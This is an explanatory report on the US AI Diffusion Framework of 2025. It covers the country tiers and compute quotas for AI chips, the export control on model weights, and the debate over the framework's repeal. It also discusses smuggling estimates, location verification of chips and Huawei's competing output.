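# The US AI Diffusion Framework of 2025: tiered access to AI chips, its repeal, and the lessons for compute governance

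## How the framework sorted countries and limited chips

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule, was a US export regulation that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in January 2025, in the last days of Joe Biden's presidency. It sorted countries into three groups with different access to advanced AI chips. It also restricted exports of model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, for the most heavily trained models whose developers keep them private. In May 2025, under the Trump administration, Commerce announced that it had begun to rescind the framework. Commerce told GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, that the text would nonetheless stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until a formal rulemaking was complete.

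A government that wants to influence who builds advanced AI can control chips more easily than ideas and code, which are so easy to copy that it can do little about them. Companies have to make, sell and ship chips. Training one of the strongest models takes thousands of specialised chips running for several months or more, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), and anyone who copies the design of such a model without its weights still has to do that much computing to train it.

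BIS first used this point of control in October 2022, when it began to require licences to sell China certain advanced chips and the machines that make them. In October 2023 it changed the technical thresholds, added more countries, and extended the licence requirement to companies with a parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever they operated. A year later it created a faster route for data centres it had approved in advance. The framework then required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with a set of exceptions.

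The licensing requirement also covered chips made abroad. Under a foreign direct product rule, a foreign-made item is subject to US export licensing if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or of a plant whose major equipment is itself such a product. BIS extended its rule for advanced chips to every destination, so a chip made in Taiwan needed the same permission as one made in Arizona.

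The framework was an interim final rule, so it took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before Donald Trump took office, without BIS first considering public comments. The text appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, on 15 January. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, though some security requirements for data centres were not due to apply until 15 January 2026. The comment period also ended on 15 May. The docket of the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) held 67 comments by mid-May.

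### Two lists and a remainder

The regulation listed the first tier, which was the United States and 18 partners: Canada; in Europe, the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Denmark, Sweden, Norway and Finland; and in Asia and the Pacific, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS chose them for their fit with US foreign policy and their safeguards against diversion, which means passing legally exported chips to a buyer or country that isn't allowed to have them. A company with its headquarters in one of these places could buy chips for use in any of them without a licence. It first had to sign a one-time certificate promising not to pass the chips to companies from outside the group, and not to rent out enough of them for an outsider to train a model whose weights the framework controlled. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security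 and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes sales to the 18 partners as free of restrictions, which is right except for these promises.

The third tier consisted of Macau and Country Group D:5, the regulation's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS kept its existing rules for this tier, under which it presumed that it would deny any licence application. The presumption also applied to companies from these countries operating elsewhere, so a Chinese firm's data centre in Malaysia counted as Chinese.

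Every other country fell into the middle tier, including Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, India, Israel, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and Brazil. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the first tier. The location of a company's headquarters also mattered, so the German branch of an Indian company could not use the German exemption and had to apply for a licence.

### What a quota was made of

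BIS set its limits in computing power, with a unit that it already used to decide which chips to control. Total processing performance (TPP) is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps (D = A × B + C, the basic operation of AI arithmetic), in trillions per second. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. The factor of 2 in the formula is there because chip makers' datasheets count one multiply-accumulate as two operations, so in practice one multiplies the datasheet's trillions of operations per second by the bit length. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The definition excludes the doubled speed that chip makers often advertise for data with many zeros ("sparse" data).

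The usual yardstick is the H100, a data-centre chip from the US company Nvidia. It can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second without the sparsity bonus, which gives 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP. The worldwide licence requirement covered data-centre chips with at least 4,800 TPP, or at least 1,600 if their performance per square millimetre of silicon was high enough, so the H100 was far above the threshold.

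A middle-tier country had a quota of 790,000,000 TPP for 2025 through 2027, equal to about 49,900 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. BIS could up to double the quota for a country whose government gave the United States assurances about protecting the chips. The regulation included a list for such countries, but it did not name any yet. An exception for small orders allowed each buyer up to 26,900,000 TPP per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s.

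These limits are fixed in TPP, so the number of chips they allow depends on the chip. Nvidia's B200, a successor to the H100, does roughly 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which is about 36,000 TPP. The table gives each limit in H100s and B200s. Its last two rows cover national validated end users, which are data-centre companies approved in advance for one country.

| Limit | TPP | In H100s | In B200s |
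|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 | 750 |
| Middle-tier quota, per country, 2025–27 | 790,000,000 | 49,900 | 21,900 |
| The same with full government assurances | 1,580,000,000 | 99,800 | 43,900 |
| National validated end user, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 | 17,600 |
| National validated end user, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 319,900 | 140,700 |

So a country that waited for the B200 would have received the same total computing power in fewer than half as many chips, because each chip is more than twice as powerful. If BIS had set the quota at 50,000 chips of any kind, switching to the B200 would have more than doubled the computing power allowed.

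The round numbers in the press come from the same calculations. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported the White House's figures as 50,000 and 320,000 "advanced GPUs" (graphics processing units, such as the H100). BIS evidently based its own figures on the H100. Dividing 633,000,000 by 40,000 and 5,064,000,000 by 320,000 gives exactly 15,825 in both cases, slightly below the H100's score.

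### Three buyers in one country

The limits interacted. For example, suppose there are several buyers in Poland, a middle-tier country with its quota of 790,000,000 TPP still unused.

Under the framework, a Polish university could have bought 1,000 H100s without a licence, because their combined 15,832,000 TPP was below the small-order limit. The university would have had to certify that it had not used up its allowance for the year, and the exporter would have had to send BIS a copy. Because the shipment exceeded 3,200,000 TPP (about 200 H100s), the exporter would also have had to notify BIS before shipping. The sale had to be direct, not through a distributor. Defense One (2025) named universities, medical institutions and research organisations as the buyers for whom the small-order exception would speed up purchases. The university could have bought another 699 H100s that year, and its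 allowance would have reset in January. According to the White House, none of these chips would have counted against Poland's quota. Splitting an order among subsidiaries would not have increased a buyer's allowance, since the allowance belonged to the ultimate parent.

The second buyer is a Polish cloud company that wants 60,000 H100s, or just under 950,000,000 TPP. If it has no special status, it needs a licence. It must attach a purchase order for the actual quantity, so it cannot reserve quota for chips it might want later. The licence generally lapses after one year, while most export licences last four. BIS presumes approval up to the country's quota, but the order exceeds that, so even if the company were the first applicant in Poland, it could expect at most about 49,900 chips.

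Nobody else in Poland could then get a licence for a large order. Once a country had used its quota, BIS reviewed further applications under a "policy of denial", which appears stricter than the presumption of denial for China because an applicant can argue against a presumption. A single quota covered the whole period to the end of 2027, though chips that failed, or that their owner sold or moved elsewhere, would no longer count towards it. An applicant who wanted more than the quota allowed could also give BIS the names of officials in its own government with whom Washington might negotiate assurances. With the full increase, Poland's quota would cover the 60,000 chips and nearly 40,000 more.

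The company could also become a national validated end user (VEU). Its chips would then count against its own ceiling, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) document *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirms that they would no longer count against the country's quota. Section 748.15 of the export regulations set this ceiling for each company in each country and applied it to the total number of chips in place at any given time. The ceiling began at about 40,000 H100s in the first quarter of 2025 and rose by 20,000 a quarter to 120,000 in early 2026, then by 50,000 a quarter to 320,000 in early 2027. BIS picked these levels to keep such companies about a year behind the largest training clusters. The Polish company's 60,000 chips would have fitted from the second quarter of 2025, when the ceiling reached about 60,000. A second Polish company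 with the same status would have had a separate ceiling of the same size.

National status depended on governments as well as companies. Section 748.15 allows BIS to seek assurances from the host government before it approves a company, but Supplement No. 10 to part 748, which lists the conditions for VEUs, makes an arrangement between the two governments a condition of eligibility. If either government ended the arrangement, the company could lose its status.

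The third buyer is a US cloud company that wants to build in Poland. Companies with headquarters in the first tier could apply for universal VEU status, a single authorisation for data centres anywhere outside the third tier. Paragraph 6 of Supplement No. 10 lists the limits, as reproduced in AGORA's plain-text copy of the regulation, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). A universal VEU could place no more than 25% of its total AI computing power outside the first tier, and no more than 7% in any single country there. Companies with headquarters in the United States also had to keep at least half of their total in the United States.

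Suppose the American company owns the equivalent of a million H100s. It must keep 500,000 of them in the United States. It may put up to 250,000 in middle-tier countries, but only 70,000 in Poland, so it would need at least four such countries to reach 250,000. Those 70,000 chips would still exceed Poland's whole quota by a wide margin, and they wouldn't count against it. For every 100,000 H100 equivalents the company adds at home, it may put another 7,000 in Poland, as long as it stays under the 25% limit. The 7% limit is a share of the company's own chips, but it was sometimes misreported in the press. Defense One, for example, wrote of a right to deploy up to 7% of "global AI capacity".

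Without universal status, the American company could still apply for ordinary licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would presume approval because the company is headquartered in the US, but according to BIS the licensed chips would count against Poland's quota.

The so-called country cap therefore limited only large orders under licence by buyers that BIS had not validated. The total number of advanced chips in Poland, for example, had no fixed limit. Poland could have 49,900 H100s under licence, plus up to 320,000 for each national VEU, 7% of each universal VEU's fleet, and any number of small orders. Chips passing through a private company's factory or warehouse also did not count toward the cap if their final customers were outside the third tier, so a server maker in Mexico could keep assembling machines for export.

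### What validated status required

To get these larger allowances, a VEU had to meet a long list of requirements in Supplement No. 10. It could have no ties to military or intelligence bodies of third-tier countries, and it had to show that it did not depend on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies based there. Its data centres had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's security standard for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data, and an outside assessor had to attest to this every year. The core server areas could have no windows, and the data centres needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a response time of 15 minutes. Twice a year, the company had to report to BIS on the chips at each facility.

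National VEUs faced extra requirements. When they applied, they normally had to give BIS a list of current and potential customers and explain how they could prove that the chips were still in the authorised country. The regulation suggests one method, measuring how long signals take to travel between the chips and secure servers nearby. National VEUs also needed a separate authorisation for each country, while a universal VEU needed only one and then had to notify BIS 180 days before the first chips went to a new data centre.

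### The control on model weights

Anyone who obtains a model's weights can use the model without the chips that trained it. The framework therefore added an entry, 4E091, to the US control list for the weights of models that took 10<sup>26</sup> or more operations to train. Under the regulation's counting method, training a simple network takes about six operations per weight for each example, two to pass the data forward and four to pass corrections back. A model with N weights and D training examples therefore takes about 6ND operations. A model with a trillion weights would reach the threshold at roughly 17 trillion examples, which for a language model are tokens (words or pieces of words).

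Exporting such weights to any destination required a licence. By default, BIS would deny a licence for any recipient headquartered outside the first tier. First-tier recipients could use an exception and store the weights anywhere except in a third-tier country, provided that the facility met the stricter security rules. The control also covered closed models trained abroad on chips subject to US export rules. It did not cover using a model over a network, so a customer in Poland could still send questions to an American model whose weights stayed in an American data centre.

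Models with published weights, usually called open-weight models, were exempt altogether, because US export rules do not apply to published technology. This exemption also moved the threshold for closed models. Closed weights escaped control if training the model had taken fewer operations than it would take, with the most efficient published methods, to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks. Write C for the operations behind a closed model and C<sub>open</sub> for that matching figure. BIS controlled the weights only if

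C ≥ 10<sup>26</sup> and C ≥ C<sub>open</sub>.

In January 2025 BIS knew of no open-weight model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so the fixed threshold applied. If a developer then published a model that would take 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to match, the threshold for closed models would rise to 4 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The National Law Review wrote that the scale could "float upwards". It could not fall, because under the regulation the number of operations needed to match a model should not be lowered when training methods improve. A developer could decide for itself whether its model was above the threshold, using guidance from BIS or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or it could ask BIS for a ruling.

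Two further provisions dealt with models that build on other models. Under the first, a developer who further trained a published model stayed exempt unless the extra training exceeded the higher of 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations or 25% of the matching figure. (The rule's preamble gives 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, but the control list gives 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>.) The second applied if more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished data generated by a single other model. The developer then had to count the operations used to generate that data and, if the other model was closed, the operations used to train it. A modest model trained mainly on the output of a very large closed one could therefore cross the threshold.

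The weights control also restricted how chips could be used. A VEU needed separate permission from BIS to train a model above the threshold outside the first tier, or to rent out chips to a company from outside the first tier for such training. This hardly mattered for the university's small order. At 40% of their theoretical 16-bit speed, a fairly typical rate, 1,700 H100s would need nearly five years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, while the Polish cloud company's 60,000 would need about seven weeks. The company could therefore have trained a controlled model within its chip ceiling, but this condition of its VEU status prevented it from doing so without BIS's permission.

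## The case for the framework

Supporters of the framework argued that computing power limits what AI developers can do, and that US firms design most of the chips that provide it. Without export limits, they argued, companies would build many of the largest data centres in countries with cheap electricity and generous subsidies, where smugglers could more easily divert chips and spies could more easily steal model weights. They concluded that the United States should trade access to its chips for security standards and cooperation with its export controls.

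Few supporters defended the whole regulation. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) came closest to a full endorsement. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wanted the rule to stay in force while officials revised it, because Chinese firms would use any pause to stockpile chips. The company also had a commercial interest, since it competes with foreign buyers for chips.

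The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, supported the framework's aims but wrote its recommendations for a "strong, streamlined successor". Its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence* sets out three objectives: steer American computing power to preserve the US lead, make importing countries uphold US export controls or face strict limits, and secure important models stored abroad. IAPS also warned that overly broad or complex rules could stifle legitimate trade and strain alliances.

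The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another think tank, took a similar position in *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (2025). The paper endorsed the core security aims but reported that the rule's complexity had alarmed partner countries, and it urged officials to write only rules that BIS could enforce. CNAS took four of its objectives from the framework: keep the lead in computing power, stop smuggling, prevent other countries from overtaking the United States, and keep adversaries from training frontier models through the cloud. It added a fifth, promoting American AI abroad. CNAS also wanted to keep the controls on model weights, or else require cloud companies to check the identity of their largest customers.

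Lennart Heim of RAND, a policy research organisation, analysed the framework more than he campaigned for it. His *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes computing power as a "strategic leverage point" for shaping how AI spreads. Most supporters wrote about competition with China, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on catastrophic risks from AI, was concerned with a coordinated pause in dangerous AI development. Its *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) discusses how export controls would affect such a pause.

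### Computing power and who supplies it

AI developers need data, algorithms and computing power. On a Lawfare podcast, Lennart Heim argued for controlling computing power because it is the only physical product of the three (Frazier, Heim and colleagues, 2025, *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule*). He did not think it was the most important.

There is fairly good evidence that a chip shortage held Chinese developers back. Anthropic quoted Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who called the chip embargo his main constraint and thought Chinese labs might need up to four times as much computing power as American ones to get the same result. As of January 2025, only 3 of the 29 known models trained at the scale of OpenAI's GPT-4 were Chinese, according to a count by the research group Epoch AI that IAPS cited.

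Anthropic also used Epoch AI's growth rates. The computing power behind leading American models was growing about fivefold a year, and the computing power behind Chinese models about threefold. At those rates, the gap widens by a factor of 5/3 each year, or about 4.6 over three years. But Chinese growth slowed in late 2021, nearly a year before BIS first restricted sales of AI chips to China, so the controls cannot fully explain the slower growth.

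Better algorithms weaken the controls. Janet Egan of CNAS said on the same podcast that DeepSeek trained its V3 model with around 2,000 Nvidia H800 chips for about $6 million. CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) reports that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halves every eight months, so after two years a developer needs only an eighth as much. In Sytsma's model, presented in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (2026), as costs fall like this, more actors find a capability worth acquiring and enforcement gets harder.

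Chip controls can delay a rival from reaching a given capability, but probably can't prevent it. Supporters replied that the country with more chips also benefits from better algorithms, and can run its models more. Heim cited a reasoning test on which OpenAI's best score took more than $20,000 of computing per task.

The claim that US firms dominate chip design has stronger support. Heim searched an Epoch AI database of about 800 models, which recorded the hardware for 250 of them, and found only two that had used chips from Huawei, the leading Chinese designer. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The main bottleneck, according to Epoch AI, is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. Huawei's limited output is also relevant to the critics' warning that buyers would turn to China.

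### Where companies would build

Anthropic predicted that within three to five years the United States could depend on data centres in other countries. It pointed to chip manufacturing, where the US share of world production fell from 40% in 1990 to 12%, and to the solar panel and lithium-ion battery industries, which Chinese firms now dominate.

Some data centres were already going elsewhere. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, said on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of capacity over a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. That was roughly Meta's worldwide capacity at the start of 2024. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a five-gigawatt campus and a deal to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, CNAS reported. Even if those chips were no faster than H100s, each year's imports would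 be about ten times the country's ordinary three-year quota.

Most AI computing power has nevertheless stayed in the United States, and data centres have so far not followed solar panel manufacturing abroad. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026, from customs records, that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. These figures combine several years, so they could hide a recent shift towards the Gulf.

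Supporters also had to assume that chips kept from foreign buyers would be used at home. Anthropic thought they would be, since chips and grid equipment were too scarce to build on a large scale both at home and abroad. Patel disagreed. He said Western data centres were short of capacity, so a significant number of the chips could not have been installed. By 2026 CNAS researchers were describing chip production as a binding constraint on new computing power, which supports Anthropic's view. Patel's objection will be stronger if power or buildings become the tighter limit.

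### How many chips reach China

The evidence for diversion is extensive, but nobody has a reliable count. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a CNAS working paper, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They extrapolated from cases in the press, multiplying the likely number of sellers by the number of chips each sold.

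As a check, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. The sellers' stated stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though Grunewald and Fist considered this data patchy and probably unreliable. They estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1% and 40% of the training compute that China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%.

The best estimate from 2026 is higher and covers a longer period. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100 equivalents, about a third of China's AI computing power. Epoch AI combined two estimates. The first, with a median of 530,000, used exports. Epoch AI added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, discounted for false or exaggerated allegations, and scaled up for undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter is detected. The second,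 700,000, used sales in China. Like Grunewald and Fist, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by sales per seller, but it also added an allowance for chips that bypass these sellers. The final figure gives more weight to the first estimate.

The table uses Epoch AI's comparison of the estimates. The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals.

| Estimate | Chips | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
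| Epoch AI, 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Epoch AI, 2024–25 | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

The two estimates for 2024 are close but not independent, because Epoch AI took its range for sales per seller from the CNAS model. Epoch AI based its detection rate partly on rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud because it lacked good data on chips.

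Two cases account for nearly 90% of the roughly 282,000 H100 equivalents in Epoch AI's list of allegations. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 and could not find about 50,000 of the chips.

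The Megaspeed case has since become less clear. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that Nvidia visited more warehouses and then said it had identified "substantially" all the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Excluding this case lowers the total for the listed allegations to about 171,000 H100 equivalents. But Grunewald also cites a news report that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments through Chinese companies that moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. The report relied on two people who know her, and some of those chips may already be included in the listed allegations.

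Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Measuring this gap requires no guesses about sellers or detection rates, though the records don't show which chips the servers contained. The gap makes it hard to accept Nvidia's claim that smuggling is "a drop in the bucket", reported in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

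Individual shipments are much harder to trace. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) identified 50 that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth only $13.4 million in total, but wrote that the true volume was almost certainly higher. Some of the supporters' examples were weak. Anthropic cited a scheme that sent 53,000 banned chips to China through South Korea for $12 million, or about $226 per chip, when an AI data-centre chip costs around $30,000.

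The framework would have made large schemes harder. A Singaporean company importing 136,000 advanced chips would have needed licences or validated status, and validated companies would have had to account for their chips twice a year. Small schemes would still have been possible. Several of the cases on Epoch AI's list involved between 1,600 and 2,400 H100s, which one or two shell companies could have bought under the small-order exception. Moving the alleged Supermicro volume this way in a single year would have taken about 83 shell companies.

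Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, which is generally legal. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Heim acknowledged that the framework did little about remote access, which BIS began to address in 2026.

Supporters had less evidence that model weights are easier to steal abroad. Heim said thieves usually steal data by hacking, and that American cloud companies are vulnerable too. Because the framework was an export control, its security standards did not apply to data centres in the United States, where companies train most of the leading models. The risk of hacking is therefore a reason to improve security everywhere, but only a weak reason to keep models at home. Location matters more if a foreign government might seize the data centre.

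### Checking where a chip is

BIS had few people to enforce this. Grunewald and Fist counted six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. IAPS therefore proposed location verification, which would let owners prove where their chips are without an inspector's visit. BIS had suggested the same technique in the framework as one way for national validated end users to account for their chips.

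A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back. If the reply takes t milliseconds, the distance d to the chip is therefore at most

d ≤ 150 × t km.

For example, suppose a server in Johor, in southern Malaysia, gets a reply from a chip in 5 milliseconds. The chip must be within 750 km, so it cannot be in mainland China, which is more than 1,500 km away. Slow equipment or a deliberate delay can only make the chip seem farther away than it is. The chip must also sign its reply with a secret key, or a smuggler could leave another computer in Johor to answer for it.

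Grunewald and Fist wanted chip designers to add this function in software, and BIS to require regular proof of location as a condition of importing chips. That could settle disputes like the one over Megaspeed, where Nvidia had to send people to warehouses to count chips. IAPS added that the method protects privacy. The method shows the server roughly where the chip is, but not what it is computing.

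For the same reason, the check cannot show whether a Chinese customer is using the chip remotely. A chip that does not respond might be in China, broken, or not yet installed. The method also works poorly near a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a server there would need to receive a reply in less than a millisecond to rule out that the chip is in China.

### Access in return for cooperation

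Before the framework, Washington traded chips for security promises one deal at a time. When Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 wanted to build data centres in the Emirates, US officials spent months helping to broker an agreement. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) recounts that they never reached a wider one with the Emirati government. Heim saw an advantage in general rules because companies could read the conditions in advance and a validated company would not need a licence for each shipment. In return, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, Washington would get data centres that followed US standards and limited their Chinese equipment.

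The May 2025 Carnegie article makes the fullest case for keeping the tiers. It argues that if the United States negotiated with every country separately, four departments (Commerce, Defense, Energy and State) could each vote against a licence or add conditions, and thousands of applications might stall. If it restricted only known smuggling routes, smugglers would move to other routes. The article notes that BIS restricted exports to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, partly out of concern about diversion, and that smuggling then appeared in Southeast Asia.

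Sympathetic analysts were less happy with how the framework sorted countries. Heim thought the first tier too rigid and wanted published conditions for joining it. The Carnegie article proposed moving Israel, Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Iceland and the rest of the European Union into the first tier, and telling other governments they could negotiate a move to a higher tier. It proposed keeping India in the middle tier with a larger quota, because a country of its size would soon use up the standard one.

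The article also recommended dropping the rule that a universal validated end user could put no more than 7% of its chips in any one middle-tier country. An American company with a million H100 equivalents could then have put its whole middle-tier allowance of 250,000 in India.

The Carnegie article proposed cutting the small-order exception from about 1,700 H100 equivalents a year to around 300, then doubling it annually for three years as chips improved. That would have raised the limit to about 2,400, above the original 1,700. Anthropic also wanted a lower threshold but didn't name a figure.

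Anthropic agreed that countries should be able to move up a tier, but it wanted them to do more in return. It proposed that countries with a high risk of smuggling sign an agreement with Washington before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 chips from US companies. The agreement would require them to align their export controls with those of the United States, act against smuggling and Chinese remote access, and stop their companies from working with China's military.

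Even those who wanted to build on the framework disagreed about the Gulf states. Soliman and Carchidi, of the Middle East Institute, proposed a "Tier 1.5" to strengthen partnerships with countries such as Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the Emirates. CNAS wanted to keep cap-like limits on Saudi Arabia and the Emirates in particular, because it thought they could overtake the United States in AI.

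## The case against the framework

Most opponents of the framework also wanted to keep advanced chips out of China. They objected that BIS would do this by limiting sales to about 150 other countries, which would then buy Chinese technology. In *America Last?*, Ken Glueck (2025) mocked the Biden administration for trying to hold China back by putting tighter limits on the United States.

Glueck is an executive vice president of Oracle, a cloud company that planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia. The investment would probably have put more than 7% of Oracle's computing power there, exceeding the framework's limit for any one middle-tier country, according to Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, in *The AI Diffusion Framework*. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia earned more abroad than at home and that 17% of its revenue came from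 China. Members of the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) account for more than 99% of the US chip industry's revenue.

In January 2025 Nvidia's vice president for government affairs, Ned Finkle, attacked the whole framework, calling it a "regulatory morass" that would "do nothing to enhance U.S. security". He said it would cover technology already common in gaming PCs, but he did not discuss smuggling.

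Microsoft asked for much less. Its president, Brad Smith, wrote in *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* that the government should keep the security standards for data centres, give the Commerce Department more resources, and abolish the quotas and the middle tier. This would have suited Microsoft, which had data centres in many middle-tier countries and could afford to meet the standards.

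### Lost sales and Chinese chips

American chip companies sell chips, invest the revenue in better ones, and sell more. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) describes this as a feedback cycle and warns that quotas would weaken it, because US firms would lose revenue and foreign competitors would gain customers. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another think tank, said in its statement that only the United States was threatening to cut other countries off. Some buyers might leave before reaching any limit. Smith wrote that middle-tier customers already worried about whether they could buy enough computing power in future.

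The quotas were very small for some countries. Harithas used SemiAnalysis projections that Malaysia would have about 3.5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2027, nearly half of it designed for top Nvidia chips. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including its share of the server, Malaysia's whole quota would have used about 70 megawatts, or 4% of the capacity designed for such chips, though validated companies could have added more chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that India and Luxembourg had the same quota, which amounted to one H100 for every 29,000 people in India and one for every 13 in Luxembourg.

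Other claims about lost markets were exaggerated. Glueck (2025) wrote about a leaked draft in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* and said the framework would shrink the global chip market for US firms by 80%. But by Harithas's figures, more than three-quarters of AI data-centre capacity was in the United States and other first-tier countries. If capacity is a fair guide to sales, even a total ban on sales to all other countries would have shrunk the market by less than a quarter.

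A validated cloud company could put up to 25% of its chips in middle-tier countries, with at most 7% in any one country, so it could have put 1% in each of 25 countries. Glueck also divided 25% by 7% and wrongly concluded that such a company could serve only three and a half middle-tier countries. Brookings made a similar argument.

Glueck had a better argument about the percentages. Because the limits were a share of a company's total chips, a company that installed more in the United States for video games or office software could also send more to Poland. He argued that a given number of chips in a country is either dangerous or not, whatever the company does in the United States. The percentages make more sense as a way to keep most computing power in the United States, which was one of the supporters' aims.

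Buyers could only switch to China if China had chips to sell. Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by a factor of four. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, most or all of them for Chinese customers, according to Investing.com's *Huawei to produce no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025* (2025). TrendForce, a market research firm, cited a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei would deliver more than 800,000. Epoch AI also estimates 800,000, but many of those chips contained processors made in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. The estimates may therefore differ partly because some count only what China can make on its own.

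Analysts agree more on how Huawei compares with American companies. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, deliberately assumed very high output for Huawei. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) used estimates from the Institute for Progress, measured in B300s, a recent Nvidia chip.

| Estimate | Huawei's output | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| CFR, 2025 | 800,000 chips | about 5% of Nvidia's |
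| CFR, 2026 | 2 million chips | 4% of Nvidia's |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 1.5 million chips | under 4% of Nvidia's |
| Feith, 2026 | 62,000–160,000 B300 equivalents | 1–2% of US output |

Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100 equivalents. Even if Huawei exported all of it, it could fill the three-year quotas of only 17 middle-tier countries.

Huawei's chips are more competitive for running models than for training them. When a model generates text, a chip's memory speed often matters more than its arithmetic speed. Assuming a price of $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT, the version of Huawei's Ascend 950 with fast memory, Epoch AI finds that it offers as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 950DTs in 2026.

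Huawei has started looking for customers abroad. In June 2026 it was considering Latin America, as Patrick (2026) reported in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*. By September it was also exploring Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). On 30 November its cloud business began selling overseas customers access to its Ascend 950 chips, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026).

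The most important case is Malaysia, whose government was leaning towards Huawei for a national AI project worth about $494 million. In *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*, Stan (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the government had signed nothing, and added that no foreign government had openly preferred Chinese AI chips before. The quotas never took effect, so they cannot have caused this, but the case shows that a middle-tier government will consider Huawei even after Washington warned that using the chip in question could violate US export rules.

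American companies had plenty of buyers. CNAS researchers described chip production as a binding constraint in 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's volume will grow from 4.5 million AI chips in 2025 to 5.9 million in 2026. Glueck himself wrote in *How we win* (2026) that demand for computing power was "exploding at an unprecedented rate". While chips are scarce, a quota in Malaysia mostly changes who gets them, and Nvidia sells about as many as before.

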